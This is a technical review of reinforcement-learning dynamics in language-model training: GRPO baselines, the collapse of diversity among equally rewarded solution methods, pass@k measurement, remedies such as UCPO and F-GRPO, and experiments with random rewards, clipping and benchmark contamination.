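If training returns to a problem 20 more times after failures have fallen to 1%, on average only one or two of the 20 groups will contain both successes and failures, so the ratio will probably stay near 4 to 1. With endless training, one method would still take over completely, but a run of ordinary length can leave a substantial minority method in place on problems that the model has mastered. The pressure toward a single method lasts longer on problems where the model still fails occasionally.

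Groups without contrast are common in practice. Bay and Yearick took the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on 215,608 mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would on average give no update, including those where every attempt in the group is wrong. In a simulated run on 6,000 problems with similar starting difficulties, the share of groups without contrast rose towards 1 as the problems were solved.

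The model can still change when a group is frozen, because mixed groups from other problems update the shared parameters and a KL penalty pulls the tied behaviours towards their ratio in the reference model.

Some training methods also remove the freeze deliberately, because they treat such groups as wasted computation. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more. With groups of eight, if a trainer resamples the same problem until it gets a mixed group, each update on that problem moves the log-ratio towards the leader by an average of at least 0.33η times the difference in shares. The minority method's share then shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, though finding a mixed group takes more and more samples. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another approach, RL-ZVP, which gives answers nonzero advantages based on the model's uncertainty at each token, even when all rewards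 are equal. Any scheme that gives all-correct groups nonzero advantages like this could make the shares of tied behaviours change again.

### Running averages and learned baselines

A running average of past rewards doesn't require several answers per prompt, but it lags behind the current average while the policy improves. The baseline is then too low, which slightly pushes the policy to commit to whichever behaviours it samples. If many problems share one running average, the baseline stays mismatched to the average reward on individual problems. For example, if the overall average is 0.6, every right answer to a fully solved problem has an advantage of 0.4, so updates keep changing the relative probabilities of equally rewarded methods on that problem.

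The running average can also do worse than no baseline. In their work on constant learning rates, Mei and colleagues tested the plain sampled gradient with and without this baseline on ten arms with noisy rewards, where the best arm started with a probability of only 2% or 3%. The learner took longer to find the best arm with the baseline. They explain that the learner mostly drew an inferior arm, so the baseline rose close to that arm's reward, and drawing the best arm then raised its logit less. This can't be the full explanation, because the baseline also shrinks the opposing steps from inferior arms and leaves the average update unchanged. The difference must come from the random fluctuations, which may help a learner escape from a bad start.

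A learned baseline predicts the reward from the prompt or situation, typically with a neural network. It can adapt to each problem, but its errors have the same effect as shifting the baseline. If it predicts 0.9 for a problem that the model always solves, right answers keep an advantage of 0.1. If it predicts 1.1, their advantage is −0.1, and sampling a method makes it less likely.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) tested a learned baseline on tasks where the reward drops abruptly at a threshold. At a learning rate of 0.00001, REINFORCE without a baseline repeatedly fell out of the high-reward region, and the baseline made this much rarer. At 0.0001, the baseline did not prevent failed runs. It also made much less difference when the optimiser adapted its step sizes. The baseline shared part of the network with the policy, so some of its effect may have come from changes to the scale of the updates.

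### Baseline choice in language-model training

The most direct test on language models is *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the group-mean baseline with a quantile. When rewards are 0 or 1, the quantile is also 0 or 1. In the default setting, the baseline is 0 if at most 60% of the group's answers are right, so only right answers have a nonzero advantage. Above 60%, the baseline is 1 and only wrong answers have a nonzero advantage. The method still divides by the standard deviation, so for large groups the average update before clipping is nearly the same as with the mean.

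On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-8B-Base's single-attempt accuracy was 39.7% with the mean baseline and 48.2% with the quantile baseline. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right hardly changed, at 71.2% and 71.6%. With the mean baseline, the entropy of the model's outputs rose sharply early in training, mostly through answers with negative advantages. The quantile baseline prevented this rise and gave about 80% of answers zero advantage.

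Wu, Huang and colleagues also give a proof that a higher baseline always produces a larger one-step change in entropy. In the proof, each logit changes by its probability times R − b, but the softmax gradient also subtracts the probability times the average of R − b, which cancels the baseline. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the average softmax update, and the experimental differences more likely come from the individual updates, their interaction with clipping, or chance.

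On easy problems, where the quantile baseline is 1, it should favour whichever equally rewarded method is already more likely. The last column of the running example's table shows this case, where right answers have no effect and each failure raises the likelier method's logit more. The quantile baseline might keep overall entropy from collapsing and still let a less likely method disappear. The experiments measured entropy and accuracy but not the shares of different correct methods, so they don't test this prediction.

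*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) controls entropy by modifying the advantages directly, beyond the choice of baseline. It reports that models trained this way stay diverse, perform better at the end of training and remain easier to train on new tasks. Unlike a baseline, a correction that depends on the answer can change the average update, and so can change which of several equally rewarded behaviours training favours.

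## Language-model experiments with several correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) creates many reward ties, because the checker gives every correct answer the same reward. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct correct solutions to 200 problems from each of four tasks. The average was 1.5 for logic puzzles about knights and knaves, 3.7 for mathematics problems and 15.7 for Countdown, a game in which the player writes an equation that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target.

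Many researchers report that RLVR makes a model's correct answers less varied, which they call diversity collapse. The theory predicts this when one of several equally rewarded methods becomes more likely relative to the others. However, most of the evidence comes from measures that don't count the methods a model uses.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Researchers average both over a benchmark. If a model solves a problem with probability s, its pass@k on that problem is

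1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For a given k, pass@k on a problem depends only on s, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time, always by method A, has the same pass@k as one that also solves it 80% of the time but uses methods A and B equally often. One method can therefore replace another without changing pass@k on that problem.

Pass@k falls when success becomes more uneven across problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, so that pass@1 is 50% and pass@64 is almost 100%. If training raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 stays at 50% but pass@64 drops to 50%. Training that makes one method rare can have this effect if some benchmark problems need that method. Pass@k can also fall when there are no equally rewarded correct answers to choose between. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026),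 in *F-GRPO*, found this in mazes with only one correct path each.

Lochab and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers directly, as the fraction of formulas in a correct answer that appear in no other correct answer to the same problem. This score can't distinguish a new method from new notation, and it tends to rise when there are fewer correct answers to compare.

### Four steps to collapse

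Lochab and colleagues explain diversity collapse under GRPO in four steps:

1. In a group of K sampled answers, a correct method with probability p appears Kp times on average, so likelier methods appear more often.
2. All correct answers in the group have the same advantage, A⁺, so a method that appears more often gets a larger total update.
3. The likelier of two correct methods therefore gains on the other, and appears even more often in later groups.
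4. Once a method's probability is far below 1/K, most groups contain no example of it, and it is unlikely to recover.

They state the third step as a theorem, in which the log-ratio of A's probability to B's changes on average by

η A⁺ K (p_A − p_B)

This is the amplification result for the exact gradient, applied to groups of samples. Lochab and colleagues add that the drift grows as the gap between A and B widens, which would make collapse accelerate. That would be true if A⁺ stayed constant, but A⁺ shrinks as the model improves. In a large group with success rate s, A⁺ equals √((1 − s)/s), which is 0.5 when s is 80%, about 0.1 when s is 99%, and zero when every answer is right.

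The running example, where A, B and C start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows which effect is stronger. In the table, the groups are of eight, the update is averaged over each group, and the ratios come from the exact-gradient path.

| Success rate | Ratio of A to B | Average change in the log-ratio per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.67 | 0.084η |
| 90% | 1.93 | 0.067η |
| 99% | 3.8 | 0.015η |
| 99.9% | 9.5 | 0.002η |

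The drift slows down even as A's lead grows. Collapse on a problem therefore decelerates once the model has nearly mastered it.

To check the four steps, Lochab and colleagues simulated a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three different starting splits, with five runs each:

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Result in five runs |
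|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The likeliest output won all five |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The likeliest output won all five |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output won three runs, and the others won one each |

In the last case, the exact gradient would have kept the three outputs equal, so only sampling can have determined the winner. The other two cases are consistent with the theory that a starting lead tends to last, but five runs are too few to show how reliably it does. A leader with an 80% chance of winning each run would win all five about a third of the time.

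The other correct outputs kept some probability. From the milder unequal start, the entropy of the split among correct outputs ended at 32% of its maximum, which corresponds to the winning output having roughly 90% of the correct probability. From the 4:2:1 start, the entropy ended at 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to a share of roughly 96%.

### A penalty for uneven splits

Lochab and colleagues argue that a policy should divide its probability evenly among correct answers. If a later change made some of these answers unusable, an even split would leave the most probability on the usable ones in the worst case. For example, a policy that gives answer A a probability of 0.625 and answer B 0.375 keeps only 0.375 if A becomes unusable, whereas an even split keeps 0.5.

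Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

log Z − τ KL(u, q)

where Z is the total probability of correct answers, q is how the policy divides Z among them, and u is the even division. For any positive τ, the only optimum is an even split with no failures. Training need not move towards an even split from the start, though. If each method has its own logit, the gradient of this objective changes the log-ratio of A to B at the rate

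(q_A − q_B)(1 − τ − Z)

A's lead therefore grows until the success rate exceeds 1 − τ (80% at the default τ of 0.2), then shrinks.

In the three-answer simulation, UCPO kept the split nearly even and failures rare. For language models, it changes GRPO's advantages by giving less likely correct answers a larger share of the group's total advantage for correct answers, which stays the same. If all the answers are right, that total is zero, so there is nothing to redistribute. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the average update still favours the leading method, though less strongly than under GRPO. With separate logits, these modified advantages should therefore slow the loss of a minority method but not reverse it.

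The weights also depend on the probability of each answer's exact text. An even split over texts gives a larger share to methods with more possible wordings.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, with groups of eight answers. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

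| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, with almost no loss in pass@1 for the two larger models and a loss of 2 points for the smallest. The largest gain on a single benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 43.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, amounts to only four of the 30 problems. On the 1.5B model, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered average pass@64 on four benchmarks from 84.5% to 80.9%, below GRPO's 81.9%.

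The formula-based diversity score averaged 0.215 with UCPO and 0.182 with GRPO. On AIME, it was 45% higher with UCPO (0.218) than with GRPO (0.150). These results support the claim that UCPO keeps correct answers more varied, to the extent that the score measures that variety.

### Why an ordinary entropy bonus does less

Like UCPO, an entropy bonus makes tied answers equally likely at the optimum, but it leaves some probability on wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one, where τ is now the strength of the bonus. This is above zero for any positive τ, contrary to Lochab and colleagues' statement that a small enough bonus leaves no probability on wrong answers. For τ = 0.1 the ratio is only about 1 in 22,000, but if there were a million wrong answers for every correct one, about 98% of the probability would go to wrong answers.

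In their simulation, a stronger bonus put more probability on wrong outputs. On the 1.5B language model, the best of four bonus strengths raised average pass@64 by only 0.2 points over GRPO.

Gai and colleagues found that the effect depends on the task. They compared the number of correct solutions with the change in pass@8 from adding an entropy bonus:

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
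|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

This fits the idea that spreading probability over the alternatives helps more when more of them are correct. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only four tasks and they differ in many other ways.

### Entropy and the covariance explanation

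Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the loss of variety by the link between an answer's probability and its advantage. For a softmax policy with separate logits, they show that one small policy-gradient step changes the entropy by approximately

−η Cov(log p, p × advantage)

where Cov is the covariance over answers drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when likely answers have high advantages, and rises when the policy discovers that a rare answer is good.

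Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and entropy fell sharply in all of them. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance followed the fall in entropy closely and was higher on easier problems.

This explains why entropy falls, but not how the policy divides its probability among correct answers. If the running example follows the replicator equation, A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3 while C disappears. Entropy still falls from 1.03 to 0.66, but only because the policy has stopped making mistakes. In the language-model runs of Lochab and colleagues, two methods meant to maintain entropy did not increase diversity. Plain GRPO had a diversity score of 0.182, compared with 0.154 for an entropy bonus and 0.174 for KL-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues'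 methods for preserving entropy.

KL-Cov penalises changes to the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance, while Clip-Cov blocks some of their updates. verl's *Recipe*, a page of documentation for the two methods, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7B model and 6.4% for a 32B model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, reports that Clip-Cov slowed some collapses but did not prevent them, and that low entropy was productive in other runs.

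Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether it matters which updates are blocked by comparing Clip-Cov with blocking the updates of a small random set of tokens with positive advantages. Average pass@1 on mathematics was almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.9%, although Clip-Cov had the higher pass@64, 75.8% against 73.1%. They also used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy still improved as much as under GRPO, so accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy.

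### Answers that the sample misses

Gai and colleagues trace collapse to two biases in training with a KL penalty. One is "reinforcement bias", in which a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. This bias alone can't cause collapse among equally rewarded answers, because proportional gains preserve the ratios between their probabilities.

"Selection bias" can change the ratio between the probabilities of equally good answers. One model of this effect samples a set of answers once and gives a reward of 1 only to the correct answers in it, so a correct answer that the sample misses counts as a failure. An answer with probability 0.3 is absent from 6% of samples of eight, and an answer with probability 0.05 is absent from 66%. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a missed answer's probability falls by a factor of 22,000 relative to an equally good answer in the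 sample. GRPO draws new answers at every step, so one miss lowers an answer's probability far less than in this model.

Plyusov and colleagues study the same problem step by step. GRPO learns from a group only if it contains both successes and failures. The risk to a rare correct method comes from mixed groups that don't include it. If μ is the success rate, ρ the probability of the rare method and N the group size, the chance of such a group is

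(1 − ρ)ᴺ − (μ − ρ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

For a success rate of 80% and a rare method with probability 5%, this gives:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group without the rare method | 30% | 50% | 56% | 43% | 19% |

Medium-sized groups, which many developers use, carry the most risk by this measure, because small groups often contain no contrast and large groups usually include the rare method. Consistent with this, GRPO had higher pass@1 but lower pass@256 with groups of eight than with groups of two, both on AIME 2025 and on an instruction-following test.

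The formula accounts for groups without the rare method, but not for the occasional groups in which it appears and gains a lot. When each method has its own logit, including those groups makes the average update point in the same direction as the exact gradient at any group size. Larger groups therefore reduce the effect of chance but do not remove the drift towards the leading method.

In a simulation, Plyusov and colleagues trained a policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. They measured the share of the initial correct probability that belonged to actions that had not become less likely. This share was lowest for middle-sized groups and nearly 100% for a group of 131,072. The same caution applies here, because an action can keep its probability and still become less likely relative to another, as B does early on the exact-gradient path of the running example.

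### What the remedies aim for

Like Lochab and colleagues, Gai and colleagues push correct answers towards equal probability. Their method, DS-GRPO, adds a bonus to the advantage of each correct answer, and the bonus is larger for less likely answers. It also penalises unlikely wrong answers more than likely ones. The bonus remains when every answer in a group is correct, so DS-GRPO, unlike UCPO's modified advantages, can keep evening out the probabilities of different solution methods on a problem the model has mastered. On mathematics benchmarks, DS-GRPO raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

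A more modest aim is to preserve the existing ratio between correct answers. According to Lochab and colleagues, Li and Li (2026) argue in *LAD* that maximising expected advantage distorts this ratio, so LAD replaces that objective with one that preserves the previous policy's ratio. The natural policy gradient also preserves the ratio between exactly tied behaviours. Training this way would keep a rare method but wouldn't make it more common.

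A developer can also reward sets of answers for being varied. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) score a set of four attempts by multiplying their average reward by a measure of their diversity, and give every attempt in the set the same advantage. This breaks the tie between equally rewarded methods. In the simplest version, a set contains two successful attempts and scores 1 if they use different methods and 0 otherwise. If the policy uses method A with probability p and method B otherwise, the average score is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. A method therefore gets a higher average score when it is rare, as in the hawk-dove game.

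Hamid and colleagues report higher success rates and better pass@k on two families of grid-world tasks and a set of creative algorithmic tasks. They didn't test mathematics. Their main algorithm needs an environment that can restart from intermediate states. A failed attempt can become more likely if it belongs to a successful and varied set of attempts.

Other methods still reward correct answers equally but train less on easy problems. F-GRPO (Plyusov and colleagues) multiplies all advantages in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the success rate and γ sets the strength. Training directly for pass@k has a similar effect, because the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of s multiplied by k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. With separate logits, such a factor changes how fast the policy moves on a problem but not its path, so the most probable correct answer still gains probability, though more slowly.

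On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, F-GRPO raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. It also improved two GRPO variants, DAPO (69.3% to 72.5%) and CISPO (73.2% to 76.8%).

Lochab and colleagues ran several of these methods under the same conditions. Averaging their results over the three models gives these changes relative to GRPO, in percentage points:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
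|---|---|---|
| UCPO | −0.6 | +4.0 |
| Entropy bonus added to the advantage | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| F-GRPO | −1.9 | +2.4 |
| Training for pass@k | −5.6 | +2.0 |
| KL-Cov | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Entropy bonus added to the objective | −0.7 | +0.9 |

UCPO did best, though its own designers ran the comparison. Every method raised average pass@64 and lowered average pass@1, but the size of the drop in pass@1 varied a lot. Training for pass@k lowered average pass@1 by more than it raised average pass@64.

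### When pass@k rises

RLVR doesn't always lower pass@k. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, as well as on programming and instruction following:

| Training | Pass@1, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
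| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, without negative advantages | 42.3% | 67.7% | 52.5% |

With ordinary GRPO, pass@64 on mathematics rose by 6 points. Reusing each batch for more updates reduced the gain, and leaving out negative advantages eliminated it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that adjusting the clipping limits is enough to improve pass@k. The fall on other tasks came entirely from instruction following, where pass@64 dropped from 80.5% to 72.9%, while on programming it rose from 30.2% to 33.5%.

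The measured effect of GRPO also depends on the number of attempts, k. In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the model before training at pass@1 and still 0.7 points ahead at k = 2,048. It first fell behind at k = 3,072 and was 3.8 points behind at k = 8,192. DS-GRPO stayed ahead throughout. Testing only up to k = 64 would have shown no loss from GRPO in this comparison. Lochab and colleagues, by contrast, found that GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B dropped below the original model at the larger values of k they tested, none of which exceeded 64.

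Training can make a model solve more problems while it settles on one method for each, so a rise in pass@k doesn't show that the model kept its other methods.

### Start, chance, shared parameters and success rates

A method can become more common in a language model because it started out more probable, because early samples happened to favour it, because updates to other answers also raised its probability, or because it succeeds more often. All four could produce the same fall in diversity. The three-answer simulation excludes the last two, since its correct answers earn exactly equal rewards and have separate logits. A starting lead and chance are enough to cause collapse in that simulation, but it doesn't show how much they contribute in a language model.

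Differences in success rate are the easiest to overlook. If one method succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, switching to the first raises expected reward, and a remedy that prevents the switch may lower pass@1. Neither pass@k nor the formula-based score shows whether the learner has switched to a better method or lost an equally good one.

An experiment could separate these causes by sorting answers by method and measuring each method's success rate during training. Repeating the run from the same model with new random samples would show how much the outcome depends on chance. Fine-tuning the model to change the starting ratio of methods, while keeping their success rates equal, would test the effect of that ratio. If a method that started out less common repeatedly became dominant without a higher success rate, shared parameters would be the most likely explanation.

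## Language-model experiments with random rewards

Suppose a developer gives each of a language model's answers a reward of 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise, regardless of its content. Right answers, wrong answers and nonsense then tie exactly, with an expected reward of γ. The exact gradient usually pushes the policy towards the likelier of two tied behaviours, but here it is zero because every advantage is zero.

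Under random rewards, an answer's advantage in GRPO averages zero whatever its text, because advantages sum to zero within a group and each answer is equally likely to receive any of them. Any change in the model must therefore come from sampling noise, which makes equally rewarded outputs drift at random, or from details of the algorithm that are not part of the plain policy gradient.

### Gains from coin tosses

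Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and changed as follows:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct final answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
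| Incorrect | A most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with a filled-in box | +13.8 |

Only the random reward gives every output the same expected reward. It raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the true reward. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the gains from random, incorrect and format rewards mostly disappeared.

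Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points with γ at 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, though at different speeds, and didn't change with γ at zero. With γ at 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers include a rewarded answer, which is roughly one group in each batch of 64 prompts.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's increased use of Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, which it could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Under random rewards, the share with code rose gradually to 95.6%. After 150 steps, the model had switched from plain language to code on 142 of the 500 test problems, and its accuracy on them had risen from 23.9% to 69.0%. These problems account for about 64 of the 78 additional right answers. On problems where the model used code both before and after training, accuracy fell slightly.

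An experiment without training supports the link between code and accuracy. Forcing every answer to begin with a line introducing a solution in Python raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

Random rewards mostly failed to help other model families. Shao and colleagues tested four versions of Llama and two of OLMo2, a model with openly published training data, and accuracy stayed flat or fell. Most of these models never wrote code. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were right, compared with 40% of those without. Writing code more often therefore could not have helped it.

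### Clipping step by step

Shao and colleagues explain the rise of code by clipping, which limits how far the policy can move before the model samples new answers. In their runs, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time, and GRPO divided them into eight parts with one update for each. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. For each token, let R be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual threshold of 0.2, the rule is:

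1. If the advantage is positive and R is above 1.2, the token contributes no gradient.
2. If the advantage is negative and R is below 0.8, the token contributes no gradient.
3. Otherwise, the token contributes its ordinary gradient.

Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average while R is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only the negative ones still count, so the average push on the token is downward. Below 0.8, only the positive ones count, and the average push is upward. Shao and colleagues compare a likely token with an unlikely one:

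| Probability when sampled | Pushed up below | Pushed down above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The likely token's upper clipping limit is above 1, which its probability can never reach, so clipping doesn't stop random rewards from raising it and can only push it up. The unlikely token reaches its limit after gaining just 0.004, and clipping then pulls it back. A model that already favours code should therefore come to favour it more, even though code earns no more reward than anything else.

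This argument leaves out the unlikely token's lower limit, which pushes its probability back up after unlucky draws. The effects of the two limits nearly cancel, leaving a weak net push away from unlikely tokens. The log-ratio of this token's probability to that of all the others combined must rise by 0.19 to reach the upper limit and fall by 0.23 to reach the lower one. With γ at 0.5, rises and falls of the same size are equally likely, so the token reaches the upper limit sooner. The push there is also about 1.5 times as strong as at the lower limit.

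*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* derives the effect of each clipping limit separately. With random rewards and no clipping, a small update leaves the entropy unchanged on average, to first order in the learning rate. Adding the upper limit lowers entropy and adding the lower limit raises it, provided that a few tokens hold most of the probability, as they typically do in a pretrained model.

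To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the code in one, and in the other two they made only one update per batch, so that R was always 1 and clipping never applied. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens and the share of answers with code both rose. Without it, neither rose reliably, and accuracy did not improve on average. The runs with one update per batch also made one-eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The runs with clipping deleted varied widely between random seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

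### The dispute over clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The paper concludes that clipping cannot be the source of the gains.

The training objective for one answer consists of an unclipped part and a correction from the upper clipping limit. They also derive a bound on the correction's size. In their runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens. At that rate, with answers of 4,096 tokens and groups of 16 answers, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction.

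However, the bound compares only sizes, and under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero. A steady push one seventeenth as large as the noise would add up to as much as the noise after 17², or roughly 300, independent answers, and training uses hundreds of thousands. The correction may be far smaller than the bound allows, and it may not always push in the same direction. The bound therefore shows that clipping matters little for a single answer, but not how much the effect adds up to over a whole run.

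Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied. Entropy fell steadily in their runs with clipping and rose in those without. They prove that unclipped random rewards can either lower or raise entropy, depending on the starting policy. With two outputs, entropy falls on average if the likelier one has a probability below 82.4%, and rises if its probability is higher. This happens because the log-ratio of the two probabilities follows a fair random walk. Near an even split, a step in either direction makes the policy more uneven, but when one output already dominates, a step back towards the other adds more entropy than a step away removes.

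What Chen and colleagues dispute is that lower entropy improves accuracy. In their experiments accuracy could rise while entropy rose, and when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, it wandered without improving. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of the G answers in a group are right, random rewards deprive the right answers of an average total advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) of

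n(G − n)/G

For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are.

This formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve. The damage it gives, n(G − n)/G, equals the total advantage that right answers would have received from a correct checker, so random rewards leave them with an average advantage of zero, however strong the model is. The formula also gives the same damage for 2 right answers out of 16 as for 14.

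### Did the model know the test?

Both explanations may be unnecessary if the benchmark problems were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, often without having seen the question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was published after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures were 0% and 2%.

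They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On five- and ten-step calculations, accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses, so contamination was not the only difference between the new test and the original experiment.

Wu and colleagues argue that contamination and clipping can also work together, because a memorised answer consists of highly probable tokens, which clipping favours. In the ten-step calculations, by contrast, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5. Clipping would affect it only if that probability left the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which they say rarely happens. On this account, the memorised answer is the most likely of many equally rewarded outputs. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar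 hypothesis, that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Part of the gain may also reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scored much higher without the official chat template, and that training largely raised its score to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection after comparing published starting scores with standardised evaluations. The starting score is also unstable, as Shao and colleagues' results show that adding a paragraph of Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training.

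Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also help models outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training broke down. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, gained much less. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. The Llama result doesn't show that gains can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that the model's sources were contaminated with MATH-500.

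### Replication on OLMo checkpoints

A stronger reply came from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026), which found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The experiments used checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training. At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average and random rewards by 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint, which had begun training on more selective data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

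The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from the later stage and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the answers themselves explain the difference between checkpoints. They stored answers written by each of the two checkpoints, assigned random rewards once, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same material, with 16 runs for each combination:

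| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Average change | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the sampled answers, on which Chen and colleagues base their account, cannot be the whole explanation. The later checkpoints also responded most strongly in supervised fine-tuning with the numbers hidden, which involves no clipping.

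Mao and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign of abilities that the model has but does not yet use. Noise could be a simpler explanation for part of the average gain, because an unbiased random walk in log-odds raises a low accuracy on average. Random shocks raise a rare type's share in evolutionary game theory in the same way. Suppose a model starts at about 14% accuracy and random updates move its log-odds of success up or down by 2 with equal chance. Its accuracy would end at 54% or 2%, an average gain of 14 points. The same steps would gain only about 6 points from 2.5%, and nothing from 50%. This simplified calculation treats ability as a single number, but it shows that a positive average across runs does not prove that the updates have a preferred direction.

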